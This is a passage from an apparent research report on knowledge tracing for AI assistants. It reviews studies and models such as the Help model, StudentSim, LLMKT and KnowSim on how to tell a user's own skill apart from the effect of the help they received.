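A good forecast also doesn't show what would happen if the assistant helped differently. Piech and colleagues used their network to choose exercises by computing how its forecasts would change after each possible next exercise. For one Khan Academy student, the best choice was another problem on finding a line's y-intercept. This method works only if the exercises caused the patterns in the data. Khan Academy students often choose their own topics, so a rise in the forecasts after an exercise may partly reflect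 who chose it. Similarly, if struggling programmers are the ones who ask for finished code, a network will learn to forecast failure after finished code, even if the code did no harm.

### Language models as knowledge tracers

All the models above represent a task only as a label. A language model can read the question and the student's answer, which often contains more information than a mark of right or wrong. FoundationalASSIST, a dataset that Worden and colleagues built from ASSISTments, can be used to test whether this helps. It contains 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students to 3,395 mathematics problems, with the full wording. In one problem, students work out how many batches of spice mix a cook can make with 9 cups of chili powder if each batch takes ¾ of a cup. The correct answer is 12. A student who writes 27 has probably multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the denominator.

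Worden and colleagues tested four language models on the records of 500 students. Each time, they gave a model at least 50 of a student's earlier answers and asked it to predict what the student would do on a new problem. In other tasks, they asked the models about the problems themselves. The models had no training on any of the tasks.

| Task | Baseline | Range of the four models |
|---|---|---|
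| Will this student answer correctly? | 51.3% | 52.3–56.2% |
| Which option will this student choose? | 41.3% | 37.6–47.0% |
| Which of two problems is harder? | 50.0% | 63.7–68.6% |
| Which of two problems discriminates better? | 50.0% | 31.1–46.9% |
| Which wrong answer is most common? | 35.8% | 35.5–47.9% |
| Which wrong answer is least common? | 35.8% | 20.5–39.7% |

The baseline for the first task is the score from always predicting success. The best model beat it by five points and had an AUC of 0.56. Giving the models 400 past answers instead of 50 made almost no difference to these forecasts. The models also tended to expect success. Llama 3.3, the most extreme, was right 85.4% of the time when the student succeeded and 12.6% when the student failed. An assistant with that bias would rarely notice that a task was beyond the user's ability.

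All four models scored below chance on discrimination, which suggests a systematic mistake. Worden and colleagues suspect that the models treated harder problems as more discriminating. An assistant that did the same would choose very hard tasks to test users without help, and would learn little from their failures.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about tracing. First, Worden and colleagues deliberately balanced the test by taking one success and one failure from each run of ten problems that contained both. Knowing a student's general ability helps little in telling the two apart, so the AUC figures are not comparable with the 0.7 to 0.86 of the earlier studies. Second, the four models tested are all open-weight and well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

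### StudentSim

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) starts from a gap in every tracer described so far, the lack of an input for explanations or hints. A developer can enter the programmer's failed attempt into deep knowledge tracing, but not what the assistant then told her. By contrast, a language model prompted to play a particular student follows a tutor's advice fluently but does not reliably reproduce that student's mistakes.

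The paper therefore scores a simulated student in two ways. Behavioural fidelity measures how closely its responses match those of the real student. In chess, this is the share of positions in which it picks the move the player made. In mathematics, it is the share of multiple-choice problems on which it picks the student's option, right or wrong. In essays by learners of English, it is how closely the rate and types of errors match. Guidance responsiveness measures how often the simulated student gives the correct response after receiving a problem, the real student's wrong response and a tutor's guidance.

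Few students leave enough records to train a model from scratch, so Yang and colleagues started from a small open language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it in two stages. They first trained one simulator per subject on pooled records, including 100,000 from 100 chess players and 23,400 from 200 mathematics students. This stage taught the simulator common mistakes and how to revise an answer after guidance. They then trained a separate copy further on the records of each of 60 other students, using 1,000 records per chess player, 153 per mathematics student and 73 per English learner. In both stages, a fifth of the training examples included guidance, ranging from direct correction to questions that never gave the answer away.

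| Subject and measure | Baseline | GPT-5.4, prompted | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, fidelity | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| English, fidelity | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Mathematics, fidelity | 0.492 | 0.612 | 0.638 |
| Chess, responsiveness | 0.272 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English, responsiveness | 0.020 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics, responsiveness | 0.613 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

The chess baseline is Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating but cannot take guidance as input. Another baseline is the small language model before training. In one chess position, three players in the test group made three different moves. StudentSim predicted all three, Maia2 predicted the same move for every player, and GPT-5.4 predicted none of them correctly. StudentSim's fidelity gain over GPT-5.4 is smallest in mathematics, where it is based on 66 answers from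 each of 15 students.

The responsiveness scores need more caution because they compare the simulator's response to help with the correct response, not with a real person's reaction. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance for mistakes already in the records, so the people who made those mistakes never saw it. A simulator that accepts every hint would score 1, although real students misread or ignore hints. Yang and colleagues defend the target by arguing that a simulator that doesn't respond to guidance would be useless for training a tutor. That is true, but it doesn't show that a hint that works on the simulator would also work on the student.

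They trained a chess tutor this way, rewarding it when its guidance led the pooled simulator to a better move. Eight competitive players rated the guidance and found no misleading error in 90.5% of this tutor's responses, compared with 75.7% before the training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 in the student's role. Their ratings for personalisation, in the same order, were 3.93, 2.80 and 2.42 out of 5. However, the StudentSim reward also included separate scores for describing the board accurately and following the intended teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 reward did not, and these may account for much of the difference. The raters judged the advice as experts, and nobody measured whether learners played better after receiving it.

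In this report's terms, responsiveness is closest to a simulated scaffolding effect, because it concerns the same problem moments after the help. A StudentSim copy of the programmer could forecast whether a hint would help her fix today's time-zone bug, but it would have no basis for predicting how the hint would affect her unaided work next month. Yang and colleagues leave learning, retention and forgetting over many sessions to future work.

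## Separating the user's skill from the effect of the help

Suppose the programmer fixes three time-zone bugs in a row, each after a hint from her assistant. With the invented values used earlier for Bayesian knowledge tracing, counting these as ordinary successes gives a final estimate of 0.98, above the usual mastery threshold, while counting every hint as an error gives 0.11. The first method credits her with the assistant's work, and the second treats her as having failed three times, although people also ask for hints to save time or to confirm what they already suspect.

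A better tracer would use a different guess rate after a hint. If a hint raises the chance of success without the skill from 0.20 to 0.60 (also invented), the three fixes raise the estimate to 0.72. Nearly half of that rise comes from the assumption that she learns a little at every attempt, and the rest from her successes.

Most early work on knowledge tracing either ignored hints or labelled them as wrong answers, according to *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (Maniktala, Chi and Barnes, 2022). Their own logic tutor, Deep Thought, had a version of the first problem. Before each step of a proof, it predicted whether the student needed help and, if so, offered a partly worked step. The predictor missed more cases of need among students who received these offers than among those who did not. Maniktala and colleagues suspected that students who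 used the hints produced such efficient proofs that the predictor classified them as experts. An assistant with this fault would stop offering hints because its own hints had made the user look skilled.

They changed the predictor to account for hint use and tested it in a controlled study. Students with the new version spent about half an hour (about 20%) less in training than students who got no unsolicited hints, and did better on a test afterwards. That comparison shows the effect of the whole hint policy, not of the change to the predictor alone. The evidence for the change itself is that the new version reduced unproductive steps during training, which the old one had not done in an earlier study.

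### The Help model

In *Does Help Help?*, Chang, Beck and colleagues (2006) built the distinction into Bayesian knowledge tracing by adding an observed variable for whether the student received help just before the attempt. In their model, help can affect the current answer (the scaffolding effect) and the student's knowledge, which carries over to later attempts (the teaching effect).

Earlier models had either the scaffolding arrow or the teaching arrow, but not both. Models with only the teaching arrow must treat the extra successes that follow help as gains in knowledge, while models with only the scaffolding arrow cannot represent any learning from help.

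Each of the four usual parameters has one value for attempts with help and another for attempts without it. The parameters are initial mastery, which Chang and colleagues call "already know", and the learn, guess and slip rates. A difference between the two learn rates indicates a teaching effect, and differences in guess and slip indicate a scaffolding effect. After each answer, the model applies the same update equations as before, using the guess and slip rates that match whether the student had help. Like the standard model, it does not include forgetting.

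Chang and colleagues fitted the model to the records of 360 young readers that Beck and Chang later used in their paper on identifiability. The children had used Carnegie Mellon University's Reading Tutor, which also helps with difficult words, for an average of 8.5 hours in the 2002–2003 school year. Here too each word was a separate skill, and a reading counted as correct if the speech recogniser accepted it. These are the average estimates, along with those from plain knowledge tracing:

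| Parameter | Help model, without help | Help model, with help | Plain tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already know | 0.660 | 0.278 | 0.618 |
| Learn | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.077 |
| Guess | 0.655 | 0.944 | 0.689 |
| Slip | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.056 |

The scaffolding effect is large. When a child doesn't know a word, the recogniser accepts it about 66% of the time without help and 94% with help. This is expected, since some kinds of help give the child the answer to repeat. The teaching effect is half a percentage point per encounter. Both effects are statistically reliable (p < 0.05).

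A guess rate of 0.655 seems too high for reading aloud, where a child can't pick the right answer from a list. It is that high because the speech recogniser caught only about a quarter of the children's misreadings, so most of the rate reflects misreadings scored as correct. A programming assistant would have the same problem if it judged fixes by automated tests that passed many wrong ones.

### Updating the estimate after a helped success

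Consider a word on which a child receives help at the first encounter. The probability that she already knows it is 0.278. She then reads it and the recogniser accepts it. With the helped parameters, the new estimate is

(0.278 × 0.991) / (0.278 × 0.991 + 0.722 × 0.944) ≈ 0.29

The success hardly changes the estimate, because a child who didn't know the word would almost certainly have succeeded too. With the parameters for unhelped attempts, the estimate would be 0.36. With an invented guess rate of 0.20 and slip rate of 0.10, which might suit a task with more reliable scoring, it would be 0.63.

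Ignoring the help makes only a seven-point difference in the Reading Tutor, because an accepted word is weak evidence of skill even when the child had no help. Where scoring is reliable, an unaided success is strong evidence of skill, so mistaking a helped success for an unaided one causes a much larger error.

A failure after help is more informative. It would lower the estimate from 0.278 to about 0.06, almost exactly as far as a failure without help would. But help prevents most of the failures that would have shown what the child couldn't do. Under the model, only 4% of attempts with help would fail, compared with 27% if she had the same knowledge and no help.

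The teaching effect enters the calculation when the child next meets the word. Before she reads it, the estimate rises from 0.288 to 0.351 if she gets help again, or to 0.347 if she doesn't. The difference is too small to matter for any decision about a single word.

### Prediction against explanation

Chang and colleagues were troubled to find that the Help model predicted new answers slightly worse than plain tracing, which ignored help. For children whose records they had not used to fit the models, the Help model's AUC was 0.612, against 0.615 for plain tracing. The correlation between its estimates and the children's results was also lower, at 0.135 against 0.144.

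The likely reason is overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data. The Help model has eight parameters for each of roughly 3,000 words, or about 24,000 in total, twice as many as plain tracing. It did fit the training data slightly better than plain tracing (AUC 0.654 against 0.652). Chang and colleagues suggested estimating one scaffolding effect and one teaching effect for all words together. An assistant would probably have to do something similar, since few users will bring it the same kind of task often enough to support separate estimates.

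They also defended the model as more informative, because plain tracing cannot distinguish a scaffolding effect from a teaching effect. This is a fair reply to the tiny difference in AUC, but it depends on the parameters meaning what their names suggest, and Beck and Chang's later work on these records gives reason to doubt that they do. Standard fitting produced such implausible learn rates for many words that a difference of 0.005 between two such rates deserves little confidence, even with a small p-value.

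A learner model could instead be judged by the quality of the decisions it supports. Project LISTEN's *Publications*, an annotated bibliography by the makers of the Reading Tutor, describes a 2013 method by Lallé, Mostow and colleagues, who used records in which the tutor had chosen the type of help at random. For each of four types of learner model, they trained a program to predict which help would succeed, then estimated the success rate from the cases where the tutor's choice matched the prediction. This test would be more relevant to an assistant than AUC, provided that success means the user later succeeds without help. If it means success on the current task, the highest-scoring policy may be to give the answer.

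### Selection: people ask for help where they are weak

Apart from guess and slip, the Help model's estimates differ most in what the children knew beforehand. They already knew about 66% of the words they first read without help and 28% of those they first read with it. The children requested most of the help themselves, so this difference reflects which words got help, not what the help did. In an earlier study of the Reading Tutor, *Predicting student help-request behavior in an intelligent tutor for reading*, Beck, Jia and colleagues (2003) predicted with 83.2% accuracy whether a child would click on a given word for help. Part of that accuracy may come from predicting the more common outcome, but the children clearly did not request help on words at random.

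Selection can make good help look harmful. Suppose we combine the Reading Tutor's figures of 66% and 28% with invented learning rates, so that help teaches children 30% of the words they don't know and reading alone teaches them 8%. Children would then know 49% of the helped words and 69% of the unhelped ones. A simple comparison would put the helped words 20 points behind, even though help taught unknown words at nearly four times the rate of reading alone.

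The Reading Tutor's makers ran into this problem in 2008. Beck, Chang, Mostow and Corbett evaluated the tutor's help with three methods, and, as Project LISTEN's bibliography records, two found that help hurt while the third found that it helped. One of the negative results came from "experimental trials" that they constructed from the logs. Despite the name, nobody had assigned the help at random. The other came from learning decomposition, which fits a curve to performance over repeated practice and estimates how much each kind of practice is worth relative to another. In simplified form,

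difficulty = A × e^(−b(u + wh))

where u is the number of earlier encounters without help, h is the number with help, and A and b describe the starting level and the speed of learning. If w is 1, a helped encounter is worth as much as an unhelped one. If w is 0, it is worth nothing, and a negative w means that the child does worse after it.

The positive result came from the Help model's Bayesian approach, which detected both a teaching effect and a scaffolding effect. The four researchers considered it the strongest of the three methods. Chang and colleagues had made the main argument for it two years earlier, that students often request help on words they don't know and that methods without an explicit estimate of knowledge discard this information.

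The explanation is plausible, and another study from the same year supports it. *A case study empirical comparison of three methods to evaluate tutorial behaviors* (Zhang, Mostow and Beck, 2008) used data from 174 children for whom the Reading Tutor chose at random between two kinds of practice. In one, the child read aloud with help. In the other, the tutor read aloud and the child identified misread words. A standard analysis of the randomised experiment, learning decomposition and knowledge tracing all gave qualitatively the same answer. The methods agreed when the practice was assigned at random, but disagreed when the child's own requests played a large part. However, the two studies compared different things, so something other than selection could explain the contrast.

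Even if selection explains the disagreement, the Bayesian answer could still be wrong. The Help model estimates a child's knowledge from her earlier readings, but her request for help may be further evidence of what she knows. The model can account for this at the first encounter through the lower already-know rate, but it has no separate way to do so at later encounters. A child who has recently learned a word is less likely to ask about it, so requests will be concentrated among children who still don't know it. The fitted learn rate with help may therefore be too low. If so, the true teaching effect could be larger than half a point, but other faults in the model could bias the estimate in either direction.

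Sales and Pane (2020), in *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology*, found a similar conflict in algebra. They analysed a trial that randomly assigned schools to use a computer tutor or not, with 2,108 students in the tutor group and 2,918 in the control group. Students in the tutor group chose when to ask for hints. Since students rarely ask for hints on problems they can already solve, a count of hints partly measures ability. To reduce this overlap with ability, Sales and Pane considered only the problems on which a student had asked for a hint or made an error, and calculated the share on which she had asked for a hint.

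They then tried three methods. Matching similar students who asked for many or few hints suggested that asking had a negative effect, and so did an analysis of how much of the tutor's benefit came through hints. The third method estimated how much the tutor as a whole had helped each type of student, and found that those who asked for more hints may have benefited more. These results are compatible, because frequent askers could gain most from the tutor's exercises and feedback while still gaining less than they would have with fewer hints. All three results could also reflect differences between students that the data don't capture.

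Selection would be stronger for the programmer's assistant than for either tutor, because the programmer decides both whether to ask for help and what kind.

### The Assistance Model

The amount of help a person needs can still be useful for prediction, even when the effect of that help is unclear. *The "Assistance" Model* (Wang and Heffernan, 2011) used it to predict whether a student would answer the next question correctly. The data came from 200 eighth-graders using ASSISTments, which counts a question as correct only if the student's first attempt succeeds without a hint, so the model predicts unaided success.

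The model is just a table. Wang and Heffernan sorted students' previous questions by the number of attempts and the share of the available hints they had used, then calculated how often the students got the next question right:

| Hints used on the previous question | 1 attempt | 2–5 attempts | 6 or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| Up to half | 64.5% | 69.3% | 65.3% |
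| More than half, but not all | 62.7% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
| All | 39.3% | 48.4% | 43.8% |

Standard tracing would treat every cell in the table except the top left as an error, discarding the differences between them. A student who needed several attempts but no hints is almost as likely to succeed next time as one who was right on the first attempt, but a student who used every hint is far less likely to succeed.

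By itself, the Assistance Model had an AUC of 0.612, compared with 0.733 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. That is respectable for a model with 12 parameters that uses no information about the skill, the student or anything before the last question. Combining the two by regression raised the AUC to 0.737, a small but statistically reliable gain. A student's record of right and wrong answers evidently already contains most of what her hints and attempts reveal about her. An assistant's log contains fewer scored answers, so the amount of help might improve predictions more there, but nobody can tell from these data.

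The lowest figure in the table is for students who read every hint and then got the answer in one attempt. Wang and Heffernan suggested that alternating between hints and attempts could be more effective for learning. Zhu (2014), in *A Prediction Model Uses the Sequence of Attempts and Hints*, concluded that it is better to try a problem before asking for a hint. That advice fits the theory behind the Lisp tutor, but the table is weak evidence for it. A student who goes straight through the hints to the answer may be lost or uninterested, and would probably have done badly on the next question anyway.

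Work that tries to correct for such differences finds mixed effects. Sales and Pane describe a 2012 study by Goldin and colleagues, which found that asking for either of the first two hints on a problem had a negative effect on average, while asking for the last one had a positive effect. The last hint in such tutors usually gives the answer. If this finding is right, students who reach the last hint do badly afterwards because of what they didn't know beforehand, and the hint itself helps them somewhat.

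Ostrow, Donnelly and Heffernan used the same information differently, giving students partial credit for answers they reached with hints or after several attempts. They compared 441 combinations of penalties. Partial credit avoids counting a helped success as either a full success or an error, and an assistant could adopt it easily. But a fixed deduction for each hint doesn't separate skill from help, because it deducts as much for a hint that points to the right line as for one that gives away the answer.

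### When every attempt has help

All these models depend on a mixture of helped and unhelped attempts. Children using the Reading Tutor read most words without help, so the effect of helping with a word could show up when a child later read it unaided. If someone uses an assistant for every task, there are no unaided attempts in which to observe that effect.

The Help model would give poor estimates from her log. Suppose its estimate starts at 0.278 and it uses the Reading Tutor's parameters. Without the learning step, it takes 11 unaided successes in a row to raise the estimate to 0.95, but 81 helped ones. With the learning step, a little over 20 helped successes are enough. Most of that rise comes from the assumed learn rate, which alone would take the estimate to 0.95 in about 30 encounters, whatever her answers were. The model would therefore classify the skill as mastered without any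 record of her using it alone.

The effects of different kinds of help are also hard to estimate if an assistant nearly always gives the same kind. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how students used a general-purpose language model with no special instructions to teach. More than 95% of its responses explained or solved the problem, and hints were rare. The study tested whether the amount of scaffolding in a student's conversations helped predict her scores on three exams taken without the model. Earlier achievement and behaviour in the conversations explained about 12–30% of the variation in scores. Scaffolding added one or two percentage points, none of the improvements was statistically significant, and the association changed direction on one exam. With so few hints in the data, this result can't show that hints make no difference.

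A developer can create the missing variation deliberately. The Help model's data come from a year when the Reading Tutor chose at random which type of help to give whenever it helped with a word. Mostow, Beck and Heiner (2004) used those choices in *Which Help Helps?* to compare types of help by how children did when they next met the word. An assistant could choose at random between a hint and an explanation when the programmer has no preference, then compare her later unaided fixes. This removes selection from the comparison, but it doesn't show whether she would have learned more with no help. Testing that would require the assistant to sometimes let her try first.

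## Estimating skill from ordinary conversations with an assistant

A tutoring system starts with a component list, a marking scheme and known difficulties, but the programmer's assistant has only the programmer's messages. From these it has to identify the skills involved, judge whether she did any of the reasoning herself, and revise its estimate. It also has to keep that estimate until a similar bug comes up weeks later.

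### Tracing knowledge through a tutoring dialogue

Tutoring conversations are the easiest to estimate skill from, because the tutor keeps asking questions and the student keeps answering them. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, treated each question and reply as a small test and used GPT-4o to supply the missing labels. The knowledge components were the Common Core mathematics standards, which list what American schoolchildren should learn. GPT-4o read the whole conversation and chose broad areas, then narrower topics within them, then the individual standards that each turn required. In a separate pass, it marked each reply as right, wrong or not applicable.

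Three former mathematics teachers reviewed 30 of the conversations and accepted 93% of these marks. They gave the component labels an average of 3.3 out of 4, and the most common fault was a missing component. But GPT-4o could usually see the tutor's next message, which often reveals whether a reply was right. On the last reply of each conversation, which had no next message, GPT-4o was right only 76% of the time. A live assistant also has to judge each reply without seeing the next message. This is hard for people too. On the last replies in the 30 reviewed conversations, the teachers were right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 83%.

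The tracer, LLMKT, is a small open language model that Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned. For each component, its input is the conversation up to the tutor's latest question, followed by a question about whether the student has mastered that component. The model's scores for "true" and "false" give a probability of mastery. The average of these probabilities across components is the predicted probability that the student's next reply will be correct.

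On 153 conversations between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, LLMKT had an AUC of 0.66, while Bayesian and deep knowledge tracing both scored about 0.53, close to guessing. The older methods had only 623 marked replies to learn from, spread over 164 components. On 2,823 conversations in which human tutors taught students simulated by GPT-3.5, LLMKT scored 0.77 and the older methods about 0.64. Even 0.77 is modest, and LLMKT's yes-or-no predictions were correct for only about 58% of the Khanmigo replies, no better than always predicting success.

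Language models seem to have an advantage only when they have conversations to read. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) compared a fine-tuned language model with deep knowledge tracing on a large public dataset of learners' responses, and the language model's AUC was 6% lower. Its errors were also larger early in a student's record, when an assistant would most need a reasonable first guess.

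### Separating skill from difficulty

One Khanmigo conversation shows a weakness in LLMKT's estimates. The student had to find a point Y on the line from X to Z so that XY was three times as long as YZ. Before the student's first reply, LLMKT gave a 0.62 probability that the student had mastered dividing a line in a given ratio. The student correctly started by finding the line's length. The tutor then asked how to use that length to find Y, and LLMKT's estimate of the same skill dropped to 0.35. The lower estimate was a good forecast, because the student then divided the length by three instead of four. But the student's correct first answer was no reason to think that their skill had fallen. The second question was harder, and LLMKT could account for that only by lowering its estimate of mastery.

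*Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the tutor's questions. It predicts whether each reply will be correct using the formula from item response theory, with one discrimination value for all questions. Ability is the gap between the scores that a language model gives to the words "good" and "bad" when asked about the student. Difficulty is the same gap for "hard" and "easy" when asked about the tutor's next question. On real conversations from Eedi, a mathematics platform, the AUC rose only from 0.649 to 0.653, but the new model can account for the tutor's help. When a tutor breaks a problem into smaller steps, the estimated difficulty falls, so the model can attribute a correct reply to the easier question instead of to greater skill.

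The separation of ability from difficulty is not secure, however. The model estimates both from the same conversation, and its predictions depend only on the gap between them, so it could raise both by the same amount as the conversation goes on without changing any prediction. This is a new form of the identifiability problem in Bayesian knowledge tracing. The difficulty estimates have some empirical support, since they correlate at 0.37 with the share of students who got each component wrong. But in one Eedi conversation, the ability estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.63 while the student answered four of five questions incorrectly. Huang and colleagues interpret the rise as gradual learning under the tutor's guidance. That is possible, but the student's answers hardly support it, and they had no unaided test to check it against.

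### Reasoning or repeating: KnowSim

In an ordinary chat, the user is often responding to an explanation rather than a question, so she may only be repeating what the assistant said. Suppose the assistant tells the programmer that her server stores times in UTC, the international reference time. She shows very little skill by replying that the times are in UTC. She shows more if she works out, without being told, that an order placed at 11 p.m. in New York will therefore carry the next day's date.

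*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on simulated users who learn, and it includes a label for this distinction. A language model breaks a reference answer to the user's question into "information units", ideas that each take two to four sentences to explain, and links each unit to those a person must understand first. A competition problem about arranging coloured lamps, for example, has 14 units, and the one on counting combinations comes before the one on counting the possible colour arrangements.

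For each unit, the simulated user is at one of four levels: unaware, struggling, partial understanding or knows well. A novice starts out unaware of 50% of the units and knowing 10% well, while an advanced user knows 80% well.

After each exchange, a language model gives every unit two labels. One describes the assistant's teaching of it as well explained, shallow or not mentioned. The other describes the user's part. "Reasoning" means that she produced something new about the unit, even something wrong, and "articulation" means that she restated what the assistant had already said. If she did neither, the label is "none". Fixed rules then update the levels:

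- A well-explained unit rises by one level. A shallow mention can only move a unit from unaware to struggling.
- Prerequisites limit the rise. The user can know a unit well only if she knows all its prerequisites well, and can partly understand it only if she at least partly understands all of them.
- Covering too much at once slows the rise.
- Levels never fall.

The rule for overload gives each mentioned unit a weight, from 0.35 if the user knows it well to 1.75 if she is unaware of it. The user's own contributions add more. Her capacity, τ, is 55% of the number of units in the problem, rounded to a whole number. If the total load L exceeds τ, each rise shrinks to this fraction of a level:

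1 / (1 + ((L − τ)/τ)²)

In the lamp problem, the capacity is 8. If the assistant explains eight unfamiliar units in one reply, the load is 14, and the user gains only 0.64 of a level on each unit. These fractions accumulate, so a second explanation would move the user up a level.

To validate KnowSim, Lee and colleagues collected 705 sessions in which real people worked with AI assistants on competition mathematics or questions from professional fields. Each participant took a short screening test that classed them as novice, intermediate or advanced, then used three assistants that differed either in teaching strategy or in the underlying model. For pairs of assistants where people's results clearly differed, the researchers checked whether KnowSim ranked the same assistant higher. It agreed with the human results in 27 of 37 comparisons in mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 in the professional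 fields (74%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. It agreed in 23 of 25 comparisons for novices, but did no better than chance for intermediate users in mathematics.

These percentages concern the direction of differences between group averages, not the accuracy of any individual's knowledge estimate. Most of the human results were participants' own ratings, and only the mathematics sessions included knowledge tests before and after. It is also unclear how much the changing knowledge levels contribute. On ratings of interaction quality, the only measure all the simulators shared, KnowSim agreed with people in 77% of 22 comparisons. A simpler simulator with a fixed knowledge profile agreed in 73%, one comparison fewer.

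An assistant also couldn't simply adopt KnowSim as its learner model. KnowSim has a transition model but no observation model, because it sets the user's knowledge at the start and doesn't need to infer it from what she does, so her mistakes don't lower any knowledge level. Lee and colleagues say that estimating a person's starting knowledge from open conversation remains difficult.

The transition model also has problems. The user's levels rise only when the assistant teaches. Her own reasoning adds to the load, by up to 1.75 per unit compared with 0.35 for restating, so working something out in KnowSim can only slow her down. Anderson and colleagues believed the opposite, that people acquire skills by doing, and an assistant that planned its help with these rules would treat missed practice as harmless. The model also never lets levels fall, which is reasonable within a session of at most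 15 turns. Over months, this rule would rule out skill loss, and it would also prevent the assistant from correcting an estimate that was too high from the start.

Still, the simulations illustrate why it might be useful for an assistant to estimate its user's level. Across nine language models, 65% of the units that assistants explained to novices had no effect because the novices lacked prerequisites or were overloaded. Of the units they explained to advanced users, 89% repeated things the users already knew.

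### What requests for help reveal

Many users never give an answer that can be marked, but their requests may carry some information about their skill. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) studied 112 pupils aged 14 and 15 at three academic secondary schools in Germany. The pupils took a short mathematics test, prepared for a second one by asking a general-purpose language model whatever they chose, and then took the second test without AI.

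The researchers sorted requests into two groups. In one, pupils wanted to understand an idea or a procedure. In the other, they wanted an answer or confirmation that their own was right. Another language model applied the coding scheme and agreed closely with an expert on this distinction (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each pupil then received a change score:

(understanding share − answer share, second half) − (understanding share − answer share, first half)

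A hypothetical pupil whose requests are 75% about understanding in the first half and 25% in the second would score (0.25 − 0.75) − (0.75 − 0.25) = −1. On average, the real pupils also drifted towards answers and confirmation, but much less, with a mean score of −0.19.

For the 89 pupils with complete data, scores on the first test explained 16% of the variation in unaided scores on the second. Measures covering the whole session, such as time spent and the share of requests about understanding, added a negligible 2 percentage points. Measures of change during the session added about 10 points, mostly because pupils whose requests moved towards understanding did better on the second test (standardised coefficient 0.29, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.49).

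The result does not show that asking better questions caused the higher scores. Some pupils may have started asking for answers because they were already lost. That wouldn't matter for an observation model, which can use a sign of low skill whatever its cause, but an assistant that tried to raise skill by steering people's requests would need evidence that the requests affect skill. The measurements are also coarse, because each pupil wrote only about eight relevant messages, so a change score often depends on a handful of requests, and the tests had few items.

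Patterns like this may not carry over to other groups. In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) used language models to find recurring habits in 1,540 conversations between 171 university students and an AI tutor for a programming course, and to score each student on ten of these habits. In one semester, adding the scores to earlier assignment marks explained a further 13.6 percentage points of the variation in exam results. In the next semester, the gain was 5.5 points and not statistically significant. The researchers caution that the habits may not be skills. They also found that such habits slightly improved predictions of success in professional developers' coding sessions, but this success measures assisted performance because the developers worked with an AI.

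### From one conversation to the next

The Khanmigo and MathDial data that Scarlatos and colleagues used doesn't show which conversations belong to the same student. Knowledge tracing therefore has to start over with each conversation, usually with only a few student replies as evidence. An assistant that can link a user's conversations has a longer record, but it can still misjudge the user's skill.

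LongTutor, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether a model can find the relevant evidence in a learner's history of 199 records, diagnose the learner's difficulty and then teach. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial-scale models on 1,000 LongTutor cases. With no special procedure, the models scored between 42% and 57% on finding evidence and between 26% and 48% on diagnosis.

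RegulaTutor adds intermediate steps. It retrieves records, draws tentative conclusions about the learner, links them to the supporting records, and turns them into a teaching policy. These steps raised both scores by about 3 percentage points on average across the five models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, improved from 57% to 76% on evidence but fell from 46% to 38% on diagnosis. Finding the right records evidently doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. Several errors in a row might come from a misunderstanding, a careless week or a run of unusually hard tasks, and the records alone may not show which.

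Cui, Pu and Grossman (2025), in *LOOM*, tried to build a lasting learner model from everyday chats. Their system works in four stages:

1. It summarises each chat as something the user was trying to learn, such as how to group customers, and estimates the user's level from the way she discusses it.
2. It combines recent summaries with its record of the user and proposes short courses, either on the same topics or on neighbouring ones.
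3. It writes the course the user chooses, as three or four modules with short quizzes.
4. It records which modules she finishes and regroups the courses under broader goals, such as machine learning.

The resulting "learner memory graph" has only two levels, goals and courses, with progress marked for each module. The system uses chats mainly to choose which courses to offer, and it treats finished courses as the evidence of mastery. LOOM thus addresses the shortage of scored attempts by creating some. This suits a person who wants lessons, but the assistant would learn little about a programmer who declines every course.

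Ten people, mostly colleagues and professional contacts of the researchers, used LOOM for two days and then filled in a questionnaire. Most found the lessons useful and connected to their earlier chats, but opinions were mixed on whether the content was correct and the right length. Cui and colleagues did not test anyone's skill before or after, so the study has no evidence on whether people learned or whether the graph was accurate. They acknowledge that the system can infer too much about what a person knows from a single conversation. They plan to add evidence such as quiz results and repeated questions, partly to distinguish someone who is studying a subject from someone who once had to fix a related problem at work.

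### Whether the estimate changes the help

An estimate is useful only if the assistant acts on it. Adak and colleagues found that most of the tutors with an explicit estimate in their review used it, but they warn that its influence can be weak. For instance, language tutors instructed to stay at a learner's level drifted away from it during long conversations. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) found that GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models responded poorly to information about students' errors and knowledge components. Only the larger Llama model showed some sensitivity to errors. Those models are now old, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that putting a skill estimate into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the help will fit it.

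Adak and colleagues argue that developers should test whether changing the skill estimate changes the help. A developer could give an assistant the programmer's question twice, once with a record of ten unaided fixes and once with a record of none, and compare the replies. Li and colleagues ran a related test on RegulaTutor. When they stopped the teaching policy from changing with new evidence, the average teaching score fell from 3.34 to 3.20. The policy updates therefore had a small effect, but the scores came from a language model judge, not from learners. Of the 88 studies in the review, only ten measured whether people learned, and one measured transfer or delayed retention.

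### Memory, teaching modes and learner models

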